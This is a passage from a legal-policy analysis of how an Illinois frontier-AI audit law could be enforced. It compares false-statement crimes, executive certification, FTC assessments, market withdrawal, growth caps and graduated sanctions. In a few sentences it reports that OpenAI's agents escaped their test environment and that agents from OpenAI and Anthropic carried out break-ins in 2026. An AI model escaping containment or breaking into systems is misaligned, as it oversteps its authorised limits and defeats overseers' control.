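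Making it a crime to lie to auditors might, like an obstruction offence, make staff more guarded in interviews. A legislature could reduce this problem by limiting individual liability to deliberate lies about material facts, and by letting people correct an answer before the auditor signs the report.

### The federal false-statement crime

18 U.S.C. 1001 is the best-known American law against lying to the government. It applies to anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement, conceals a material fact by a trick or scheme, or uses a document they know to contain a materially false statement. The statement doesn't have to be under oath. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

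The matter must fall within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government, but the speaker doesn't have to be talking to a federal official. In *United States v. Wright* (1993), an appeals court applied the section to an Oklahoma water plant operator who had sent false water-quality readings to state authorities, because the federal Environmental Protection Agency retained authority over the state's programme. No federal agency has a similar role in the Illinois audits, so a manager who lies to an Illinois auditor wouldn't normally commit this crime, even if the lie concerns a weapon that could cause mass deaths in several states.

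This could change if developers complied with the Illinois Act by following an equivalent federal law, which Section 17 allows once the state has designated one. An audit under that federal law would probably be a federal matter. A false audit report could also become a federal matter if the developer knowingly submitted it to a federal agency, for example to win a contract.

### When the FTC orders an assessment

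The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, often settles privacy and security cases with an order that requires the company to hire an outside assessor. These assessments are more like the Illinois audit than financial audits are, because the assessor examines whether a technology company follows its own programme for protecting the public. Past assessments show that assessors can miss a lot.

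A 2012 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order required Facebook to get a privacy assessment every two years. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had repeatedly broken the 2012 order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

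Twitter had been under a similar order since 2011. According to the FTC, between 2013 and 2019 the company asked more than 140 million users for phone numbers or email addresses to secure their accounts, and also used them to target advertising. The order required regular outside assessments during this period, but the public learned of the practice only when Twitter disclosed it in October 2019. The company paid $150 million in 2022.

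Neither settlement established that the company had lied to its assessor. The assessors may not have examined the relevant practices. Companies had considerable influence over how their assessors understood the privacy programme, and an assessor can confirm that a programme matches management's description without discovering that the company misuses data. A ban on lying to auditors wouldn't solve this problem, because a company doesn't have to lie about a practice the auditor never asks about.

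The FTC's later orders against both companies forbid them to misrepresent facts that are material to the assessment. The orders also prevent the assessor from basing a finding primarily on management's assertions, so the assessor has to look at evidence such as documents and test results. A company that breaks an FTC order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation, and each day of a continuing breach can count as a separate violation. These rules bind only companies that are already under such an order.

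The FTC can also sue a dishonest assessor for deceiving consumers. In 2014 it accused TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it claimed to carry out. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. An AI auditor that advertised thorough testing but didn't do it could face a similar case, if the FTC could show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers.

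### Should an executive sign too?

Only the lead auditor has to sign the Illinois audit report. Nobody at the developer has to sign it, the public summary, or a statement that the auditor received truthful answers. By contrast, Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act directs the SEC to require a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly financial report.

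The two executives certify, among other things, that:

- to their knowledge, the report contains no materially untrue or misleading statement;
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them;
- they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls over financial reporting;
- they have also disclosed any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls, whether or not it is material.

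Section 906 of the same Act requires a separate certification. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the legal requirements can receive up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is willful.

Certification probably helps most before anyone signs, because an executive who is personally at risk has a reason to ask staff which tests they ran and to demand written answers. It also makes it harder for the executive to claim later that safety was someone else's responsibility.

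But proving what an executive knew can be difficult. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged with false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the accounting fraud. Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Certification can also become routine, with managers at each level signing because those below them have signed.

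Section 418 of Britain's Companies Act requires the directors' report to state that, as far as each director is aware, there is no relevant information that the auditor doesn't know about. Each director must also have taken the steps they ought to have taken to find such information and make sure the auditor has it. A director can go to prison for up to two years if they know that the statement is false, or are reckless about whether it is, and don't take reasonable steps to stop the report from being approved.

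A signed statement from a senior manager responsible for compliance would fit the Illinois Act well. The manager would confirm that the auditor had received every relevant test result, including unfavorable ones. This would be easier to check than the broader statement that SB 1047 would have required from an officer. Wiener removed the perjury penalty for that statement before the bill passed.

### A safety test that nobody ran

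Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. In August 2028, the developer releases a model without running the test because the team is behind schedule. In October, the auditor asks the safety manager about the test. The manager knows that nobody ran it but replies that the model passed in July. The auditor accepts this answer and reports that the developer "substantially complied". In December, the developer repeats this finding in its public summary.

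If the developer has no earlier violations, it could owe up to $7 million in Illinois. Releasing the model without the test violated its framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The lie to the auditor and the false summary could each add up to $3 million as subsequent violations. If the ban on false statements doesn't cover private statements to an auditor, the maximum falls to $4 million. It falls further if "subsequent violation" means one that comes after an earlier judgment.

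The developer would have a reasonable defence for the summary if the executives who approved it believed the audit. The attorney general would reply that the company can't rely on an audit that its own manager corrupted. Courts generally attribute an employee's knowledge to the company when the employee acts within the scope of their job, but under the good-faith exception a court might look instead at what the people who made the statement believed. The developer would still be liable for breaching the framework, because that breach doesn't depend on good faith.

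The next table shows how the other laws would apply to the same facts. The SEC rule, the British offences, the federal crime and the FTC orders don't cover an ordinary Illinois safety audit, so their entries show how they would apply if legislators or regulators extended them to one. The last column is for the case where the auditor knew the manager was lying and signed anyway.

| Law | Safety manager | Developer | Auditor who knew |
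|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No penalty | Up to $7 million | No penalty |
| California AB 1405, if it covers the audit | Not covered | Not covered | Removal from the registry and referral |
| SEC Rule 13b2-2 | Liable if an officer or director directed her to lie | Not covered by this rule | Other securities rules apply |
| UK Companies Act, Sections 501 and 507 | Up to 2 years in prison | May depend on her seniority | Fine |
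| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Up to 5 years in prison | Criminal fine | Up to 5 years in prison |
| FTC order | Usually no personal penalty | Civil penalty for each violation | Not bound by the order |

An executive certification would add the chief executive to the list only if the chief executive knew about the manager's lie, because an executive who didn't know could sign honestly.

The result also changes if the manager believed what she said, for example because a deputy had told her that the test was finished and she repeated this without checking. She wouldn't have committed the federal crime, because she didn't lie knowingly. She could be guilty under Section 501 only if she was reckless, for example because she had seen an email suggesting that the team had skipped the test. The developer could still owe a fine in Illinois if it was unreasonable for her to answer without looking at the results.

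An auditor that accepted the manager's oral assurance that the test had taken place would also face no penalty in Illinois, however careless it was. Under AB 1405, it might have broken the duty to follow widely recognised industry standards, since a competent auditor would have asked for the test results. A slide or short summary would still leave the auditor relying on the manager's word. The original test logs would be much harder to fake, and asking for them might have led her to admit that the test had never taken place.

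## Sanctions other than fines

A developer that can afford $3 million a year can pay Illinois's fines instead of being audited. Regulators in other fields can also use sanctions that work on rich companies, from publishing a company's name to taking its product off the market. The table lists these sanctions from mildest to most severe.

| Sanction | Example | Who imposes it | Finding required | How it ends |
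|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming | List under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act | SEC | US inspectors couldn't fully examine the company's audit firm | The company's accounts come from a firm that inspectors can examine |
| Corrective order | FTC privacy order | FTC, usually by settlement | Unfair or deceptive practice | Usually after 20 years |
| Injunction | Illinois Consumer Fraud Act | State court | Deceptive or unfair practice | The court lifts it |
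| Exclusion from public contracts | Federal debarment | Official at a federal agency | Serious misconduct, on the balance of the evidence | Generally within three years |
| Limit on release | Illinois SB 315, Section 18 | The statute itself, with penalties from the state agency | No current disclosure statement, or an unpaid fee | The developer files and pays |
| Limit on growth | Wells Fargo asset cap | Federal Reserve | Failures of governance and risk management | The Federal Reserve accepts the reforms |
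| Withdrawal from the market | EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | No end date in the article |
| Deletion | FTC order against Everalbum | FTC, by settlement | The company built the model with wrongly used data | Permanent |

### Public naming

The Illinois agency's public list includes only large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, and the Illinois General Assembly's Act doesn't require the list to mention audits. The agency could probably add a column for audits, because Section 18 of the Act keeps only contact details off the list. Developers must already send the agency their redacted audit reports, so it would only have to record which reports it had received.

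A column like this would cost the state almost nothing, and a developer could clear its name by producing a report. Naming a developer whose auditor was running late would be unfair, but the agency could print the reason next to the name. The bigger weakness is that naming hurts a company only if customers or investors react.

### Corrective orders

A corrective order tells a company to fix a particular problem, usually by a set date. The Illinois agency can't issue one, and the auditor's recommendations don't bind the developer. The attorney general could negotiate a settlement in which the developer promises to make the changes, but would be bargaining with the threat of a fairly small fine.

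A bill in Congress has a more detailed procedure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would report to the department and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. After each report:

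1. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will carry out the recommended corrections.
2. The verifier has seven days to state whether those plans are adequate.
3. The developer sends the department a report containing the verifier's opinion, no later than 30 days after it received the original report.

A developer that skipped one of its steps could owe up to $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to make the corrections. Even after a verifier reported that the plans were inadequate, the department could still lack clear power to order better ones until a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for tools for the government to push companies to close such gaps earlier.

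### Could Illinois get an injunction?

An injunction would be more useful than another fine against a developer that refuses to hire an auditor. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, and a judge can keep raising the penalties until it complies, without the $3 million limit in Section 25. Unlike SB 1047, SB 315 provides only for civil penalties, so the attorney general would have to rely on another law to seek an injunction.

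The Consumer Fraud Act is the most promising source of sanctions other than fines. It lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a deceptive practice, and in serious cases the court can suspend a company's authority to do business in the state. If a developer advertised yearly independent audits but had never had one, the attorney general would have a good case. However, the developer could respond by deleting the advertisement, and the court might then see no reason to order an audit. The Act would be harder to use against a developer that had never mentioned audits to consumers.

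Public nuisance law covers unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against gun makers and dealers in 2004, and a missing audit is further from injury than a gun sale. The attorney general would need evidence that the model itself was dangerous.

The attorney general could still ask a court to use its general power to stop a continuing violation of the law. A judge would probably ask why the penalties in the Act weren't enough, and might conclude that legislators who listed only penalties didn't want injunctions. The attorney general's best case would be against a developer that had paid the fine for several years and still had no auditor, since the penalties would plainly have failed. I expect a request over a first missed audit to fail.

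Legislators could fix this with one sentence, like the one in the FRONTIER Act that would let state attorneys general who opt in to the federal scheme seek injunctions as well as penalties. The same bill would override state laws on frontier AI audits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites the office of co-sponsor Lori Trahan as saying that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Illinois would lose its own audit rule, but its attorney general could opt in and gain stronger powers to enforce the federal one.

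### Exclusion from public contracts

A federal agency can debar a contractor, which bars it from new contracts across the federal government. The grounds include fraud, false statements and other conduct serious enough to cast doubt on whether the company is a responsible supplier. Debarment is supposed to protect the government rather than punish the company, so a company can often end it early by replacing managers or improving its controls. Missing an Illinois audit would be weak grounds for debarment, but lying about the audit in a federal bid would be much stronger grounds.

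Illinois can suspend its contractors for up to 10 years, but only for breaking the state's procurement code or failing to meet contract terms. SB 315 doesn't add a missed audit to those grounds. State bodies could get much the same result by requiring the audit in their contracts, so that a supplier without a current report would be in breach. Such a requirement might survive the FRONTIER Act, which preserves states' power to set rules for the AI systems they buy.

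The effect of losing state contracts would depend on how much the developer sells to the state. Losing a contract worth a few million dollars would barely matter to a company with billions in revenue, and the state's staff would lose a tool they use. A rule that covers only new contracts would avoid most of the disruption to staff.

### The filing requirement in Section 18

Section 18 contains the only outright ban in the Illinois Act. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model wholly or partly in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its fee. The statement gives the developer's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The developer must renew it every year, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

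The Act does little to enforce the ban beyond imposing a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. At the run rate given earlier, Anthropic takes in $1,000 in about half a second. Section 18 does not let the agency take a model offline. The penalty clause also refers to a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines, although a court would probably read it as a frontier model belonging to a large developer.

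Filing doesn't depend on having had an audit. A developer that never hired an auditor in 2028 could renew its statement in 2029, stay on the public list and lawfully keep operating its models. Suppose legislators changed this, so that a renewal had to include the audit report for the previous calendar year, and the developer's renewal fell due on 1 March 2029:

| | Section 18 now | With an audit condition |
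|---|---|---|
| Can the developer renew without an audit? | Yes | No |
| May it operate its models in Illinois after 1 March? | Yes | No |
| Who can act on the missing audit? | The attorney general, in court | The attorney general, and the agency after a hearing |
| Maximum penalty after 180 more days, for a first violation | $1 million | $1.18 million |
| Place on the public list | Stays | Lapses |
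| Deadline for finishing the audit | None | 1 March 2029 |

The deadline is the most valuable change, and the extra money is trivial. Under the present Act, a developer can argue for months about whether an unfinished audit counts as a missed one. With a renewal date, the only question would be whether the developer had a report to file by then. Some business customers might also be able to end their contracts, because these often require the supplier to operate lawfully.

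The ban could be disproportionate. A company's main product could become illegal in Illinois because its auditor fell ill and missed the deadline. An auditor could also take advantage of the deadline by charging more to finish on time. Legislators could address both problems by allowing a short extension and applying the ban only to new models, so that existing customers can keep the models they already use.

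The condition should require a complete report, not a favourable one. If a developer needed a good result to stay in business, the auditor would become a licensing authority paid by the company it licenses, and would face much more pressure than it does now. The auditor's certificate in the June 2024 version of SB 1047 had this problem.

The agency may be able to create a weaker link without new legislation. Section 18(b) requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the Agency", so the agency could ask for the auditor's name and the date of the last report. A developer that answered falsely would owe $1,000 a day until it corrected the answer. The words in subsection (b) would add nothing if the list in subsection (c) of what the statement must identify were complete, though a developer would argue that it is. The agency could not refuse a statement in which the developer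 truthfully answered that it had no auditor.

### Federal bills that would bar release

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced on 29 September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go further. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release such a model, even as open source, without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

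The bill does not require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that handed over everything required could release a model that had done badly. The ban would therefore protect the government's access to information but leave the decision about release to the company. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including any licensing rules, within 360 days.

The FRONTIER Act copies the filing bar from Section 18 but raises the penalty to $10,000 a day. As in Illinois, the filing would not depend on an audit.

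Neither proposal has come close to passing. LegisLetter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938* shows no action on the Senate bill since its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July 2026. According to Saxena, its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that Congress could combine his AI bills into a package for a vote in December. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

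### Limits on growth: Wells Fargo and Boeing

In September 2016, regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined the bank Wells Fargo $185 million because its staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. More abuses emerged, and on 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Before it could grow past that limit, the bank had to improve its board's oversight and its risk management, have an independent reviewer check the changes, and get the Federal Reserve to accept them.

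The cap stayed in place until 3 June 2025. Over roughly the same period, the bank's rival JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to more than $4 trillion. A cap like this suits the punishment of a very large company because its cost rises with every opportunity the company has to turn down, and regulators don't need to guess the right size of the penalty in advance. Existing customers kept their accounts. The Federal Reserve relaxed the cap for emergency loans in April 2020, when the pandemic made it a problem for small businesses.

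However, seven years is a long time for a bank to take to fix its problems. The delay could mean that the problems were deep or that the cap hurt less than it seemed to, and it's impossible to tell which from the dates alone.

The FAA's limit on Boeing was shorter and, at first, less of a burden. On 24 January 2024, less than three weeks after a door panel blew out of a 737 MAX, the FAA announced that it would not let Boeing expand production of the plane, which held output to 38 a month. The limit had little effect for much of 2024, because quality problems and a strike kept Boeing's output below it. Boeing reached the limit only in 2025, and the FAA raised it to 42 that October after inspectors had reviewed the production lines.

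For an AI developer, the equivalent could be a freeze on releasing new models. Companies release models often, so a freeze would affect them quickly, without disrupting people who use their existing models. Unless the freeze also covered internal use, a company could still use a more powerful model internally, where some of the risks in its framework arise.

### A trading ban that never happened

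The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act is the closest precedent for enforcing an audit rule without fines. US law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in America. China had long refused to allow full inspections of firms there. Under the Act, which became law on 18 December 2020, the SEC had to ban trading in a company's shares if the Board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Neither the SEC nor the Board could waive the ban out of sympathy for a company.

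The sequence was fairly quick:

- **December 2021:** the Board determined that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, and the SEC began naming the affected companies the following March.
- **August 2022:** the Board and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement on access.
- **September to November 2022:** inspectors examined audit files in Hong Kong.
- **15 December 2022:** the Board withdrew its 2021 determination.
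- **29 December 2022:** Congress shortened the three years to two, which kept up the pressure.

The SEC never had to impose the ban. In May 2023, the Board reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had reviewed, so the access was valuable. The threat worked partly because the date was known and officials had little discretion to withdraw it. China also had other reasons to keep its companies listed in New York, so the Act was not the only reason the Board gained access.

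The ban would have been harsh on the companies, because many could not have opened their auditors' files without breaking Chinese law. An AI developer would have less reason to object, since it decides what its auditor sees. Illinois could adopt a similar rule under which a developer with no proper audit report for two years in a row would automatically lose the right to release new models in the state.

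### Withdrawing a model in Europe

The European Commission already has the power to take a general-purpose model off the market. The European Commission's *Article 93*, a page with the AI Act's text as amended in July 2026, lets it request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU;
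- mitigation, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most powerful models. If a provider neglects its safety testing, the Commission can fine it, but would have to rely on one of the other two items to request a fix. Only the item on mitigation requires a prior evaluation, so on a literal reading the Commission needs a firmer basis to request a safeguard than a recall. A court would probably correct for this, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate and a recall is the hardest to justify.

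The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but the same meanings probably apply to models. Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new users, while recall also takes it away from existing users or disables it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission would typically evaluate the model first, under detailed rules that came into force on 10 August 2026. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Otherwise it requests the measure, and a provider that fails to comply risks a fine under Article 101.

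Article 93 sets no expiry date for restrictions and no procedure for lifting them. It also has no rule on whether the Commission can reopen a case if a provider breaks a binding commitment, although the Digital Services Act has one for platforms. A company whose model was off the market would have to persuade the Commission that the danger had passed, or go to court.

On 11 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it won't have to rely on companies' accounts of their models. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have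 requested a withdrawal.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power, with much tighter time limits. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding with reasons, and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding on current facts. The developer could ask for a hearing and apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer the application.

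Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years. A missed audit alone wouldn't justify an order. A licensed verifier would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the ordinary yearly auditor would have no such duty.

### Users who depend on a model, and copies nobody can recall

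A strong objection to withdrawing a model as punishment for an audit breach is that it could harm people who did nothing wrong. For example, if a hospital uses a model to sort urgent messages from patients and a regulator withdraws it overnight because the developer obstructed its auditor, patients might be worse off than if the model had stayed in use. The objection is weaker if the model itself is dangerous, and a regulator can limit the harm by closing the model to new customers first or exempting critical users. The FRONTIER Act expressly allows orders that cover only particular users, purposes or means of access.

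Withdrawal also fails when a developer has already published the weights, so a sanction on an open model has to come before release to do much good. A regulator can make the developer remove its download page, but not the copies on other people's computers. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions of a model, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. However, the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights would probably be free to keep using them.

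### Deletion

The FTC has ordered several companies to destroy algorithms and the data behind them. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about facial recognition and kept their photos after they closed their accounts. The company had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos. By then it had closed the photo app and become Paravision, which sold facial recognition. It said its newest model didn't use those photos, so the order may have had little effect on its business.

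Later cases followed the same approach:

- **March 2022:** WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data from children under 13 and to pay $1.5 million.
- **May 2023:** the FTC announced a settlement requiring the camera company Ring to delete models derived from videos its staff had unlawfully viewed.
- **December 2023:** the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial recognition data and algorithms, and to stop using the technology for security for five years.

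Deletion makes sense in these cases because the company would otherwise keep a benefit it gained by breaking the law. A developer that misses an audit didn't obtain its model by missing it, so the same reasoning doesn't apply. Deletion could also destroy evidence, since an investigator may need the weights to repeat a safety test. If a model is too dangerous to use, keeping a sealed copy under strict security until any case is over would be better than deleting it.

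### The case for graduated sanctions

An authority that can only impose a small fine or shut a company down will often impose the fine or do nothing. In 2005, three years after the audit firm Arthur Andersen was convicted and collapsed, federal prosecutors had evidence that KPMG, another of the largest audit firms, had sold fraudulent tax shelters. They agreed to defer prosecution in return for $456 million and outside monitoring, and many observers thought they feared destroying a second firm.

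The legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should start with mild measures and escalate only if a company refuses to cooperate. Most companies should comply early if they believe that the harsher steps will follow. Illinois could apply this to audits by giving each step a fixed date, as in this illustrative schedule:

| Time since the audit report was due | Sanction | Who acts |
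|---|---|---|
| 1 day | The public list marks the developer as unaudited | State agency |
| 60 days | An order to finish the audit by a set date | Court, at the attorney general's request |
| 120 days | No new state contracts | State procurement officers |
| 180 days | No new frontier models in Illinois | State agency, subject to appeal |

Every sanction in the table would end when the developer produced a complete report, so the developer would have a reason to comply at any stage. A developer whose auditor is two weeks late would face only a note on a website. The table doesn't include withdrawing existing models because that should require evidence that a model is dangerous, however long the audit has been missing.

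A company could abuse the schedule by waiting until day 179 every year. Illinois could prevent this by starting repeat offenders further down the table. The schedule would also be too slow if an auditor found an immediate danger, so the state would need a separate emergency power with a short time limit, like the one in the FRONTIER Act. A developer might also stop offering new models in Illinois rather than accept an audit. That seems unlikely for a company that wants customers nationwide, but a federal rule would remove the option.

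## Who can enforce an audit duty and how breaches come to light

Only the Illinois attorney general can sue a developer for skipping its audit, since the Act rules out private suits. Section 35 also bars cities from making their own rules. Large Illinois cities normally have "home rule", a constitutional power to legislate on local matters, but the legislature can reserve a subject for the state. Chicago can't pass its own audit ordinance, but it could probably still ask for an audit report when it buys AI services, because setting terms for its own purchases isn't regulation.

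### The case for a single enforcer

A single enforcer suits a law with so many undefined terms. If customers, competitors and cities could all sue, judges might interpret "substantially complied" differently, and a competitor could use a lawsuit to look for trade secrets. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would make private actors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The attorney general's role partly addresses this objection, because an auditor's harsh reading of the Act can't lead to a fine unless the attorney general agrees with it and persuades a court.

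The drawback is that nobody else can step in if the office lacks the staff, expertise or will to act. Courts rarely order a public lawyer to bring a case. An audit case would compete with consumer fraud and civil rights cases for the same lawyers, and the state could easily spend more on expert witnesses than the $1 million it could recover for a first violation.

Under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, public officials could enforce the rules but private plaintiffs couldn't. The July text in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the federal attorney general, and any state attorney general who opted in, sue a very large developer that broke the rules on licensed verifiers. To prevent duplicate cases, a state would normally have to notify the federal attorney general before suing. It couldn't sue over violations already covered by a pending federal case, and a later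 federal case would pause the state's. One reluctant official therefore couldn't block enforcement, but a weak federal case could delay a stronger state one.

### Who pays for enforcement

Large frontier developers pay the cost of administering the Illinois Act. The state emergency management agency estimates the cost for the year, adds any deficit from earlier years and charges each developer its "pro rata share". The Act doesn't cap the charge or define the share. If administration cost $3 million and six developers registered, an equal split would be $500,000 each, but a split by revenue would put most of the cost on the largest companies.

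The duty to pay begins on 1 January 2027, a year before the first audits. The agency could use that year to hire people who understand frontier models and publish guidance on what it expects from an audit report. The guidance wouldn't bind the courts, but developers and auditors could both work from it.

The fee goes to the agency, which can't sue over a missed audit. It is unclear whether "administration" includes the attorney general's legal costs. Penalties go into a fund for the attorney general's work, but only after the office wins or settles a case. The office therefore needs money from the state budget to bring its first case, unless the agency can share its fee income or lend its experts. The Act requires the agency and the attorney general to consult each other on several tasks, but it doesn't require the agency to refer a suspected breach to the attorney general.

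### How a breach comes to light

The attorney general could learn of a breach in several ways, and each works best for a different kind of breach.

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | A missing or unpublished report | No fixed date by which a report must exist |
| Published audit report | A breach that the auditor found and considered material | The developer redacts the report |
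| Employee | Obstruction, false statements, destroyed records | Someone has to risk their career |
| Incident report | A failure of safeguards | Covers few incidents, usually after the harm |
| Member of the public | An incident noticed outside the company | The state doesn't have to review it |

An incident report could be the most useful lead on a corrupted audit. Suppose an auditor praised a developer's controls in October 2028, and a serious incident in March 2029 showed that staff had switched the controls off a year earlier. The attorney general would then have a reason to ask what the developer had told the auditor. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, in addition to its 72-hour report to the state.

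But many alarming events don't count as critical safety incidents. A break-in like the ones OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents carried out in 2026 might not be reportable if nobody was hurt, the damage fell far short of a catastrophe, and the agents hadn't deceived their developer. The state might then learn of it from the victim or the press.

Illinois has no routine way to check an audit for itself. It can't order a second audit or send inspectors, so it depends on someone else to notice a bad audit. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, including to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Federal officials could also demand the complete report and its supporting materials, and a licensed verifier could refer violations to the attorneys general. Repeating even a few assessments a year would make it riskier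 for a developer to mislead its verifier.

### Which whistleblowers the Illinois Act protects

Section 20 of the Illinois Act protects "covered employees", the Act's term for members of a frontier developer's risk staff. The developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the report. It also may not use a contract to prevent the report. The section protects reports to the agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not disclosures to journalists.

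Covered employees can call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, and developers must inform them of their rights. A large developer's internal channel for warnings must also accept anonymous reports. The developer doesn't have to share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

Many people who might see an audit go wrong don't have safety jobs. For example, an accountant might learn that managers had threatened to cancel the auditor's contract. Section 90 of the Act protects these employees by amending Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to forbid an employer from retaliating against any employee who in good faith discloses, or threatens to disclose, a violation of the AI law.

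An outside auditor isn't a covered employee, but the amendment may protect the auditor's staff. Several older parts of the Whistleblower Act protect reports about the activities "of the employer", but the new sentence covers "any violation" of the AI law, whoever commits it. Read literally, it stops an audit firm, which is also an employer, from dismissing a staff member who tells the attorney general that a client broke the law.

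This protection would be incomplete, because the developer could still drop the audit firm or sue it for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce agreements that hide lawbreaking from the authorities, but few auditors would want to test that in court. To be protected, a self-employed auditor would first have to show that they counted as an "employee". Legislators could settle the matter by expressly allowing auditors to report violations to the state.

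A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would protect independent contractors as well as employees, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That might protect outside auditors better, but the draft covers only reports of federal violations, so it would not protect someone who reported a missed Illinois audit.

Location could be a bigger problem for the developer's own staff. Illinois courts presume that a state law doesn't apply outside Illinois unless the legislature clearly intended it to, and Section 20 doesn't specify where a covered employee must work. Many frontier AI employees work in California, where SB 53 protects staff who report breaches of that law or a specific danger from a catastrophic risk. A missed Illinois audit may be neither, so a San Francisco employee who reported one might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

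### Complying through an equivalent federal law

Section 17 lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois rules, once the state agency has designated it as equivalent. The agency can designate one only if it:

- has incident-reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, though reports needn't go to Illinois;
- aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways;
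- requires independent audits, with requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

A developer then declares to the agency that it intends to use the federal route, and can later revoke that choice. It counts as complying with the Illinois Act only "to the extent" that it meets the federal requirements. Failing to meet them violates the Illinois Act, so a developer that chooses the federal route and then ignores it still faces state enforcement.

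The attorney general might still struggle to win a fine for such a failure, because Section 25 doesn't penalise every violation of the Act. A developer that skipped its federal audit could argue that the penalty applies only to the audit "required by subsection (d) of Section 10". The attorney general would reply that skipping the federal audit also ends the developer's deemed compliance, so the Illinois audit is required again. The attorney general's reading seems better, since Section 17 would otherwise let a developer avoid the fine by switching to a federal law it didn't intend to follow.

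No federal law requires frontier developers to have these audits, so they can't yet use the alternative in Section 17. A voluntary scheme such as the White House accord can't qualify because it doesn't require anything.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

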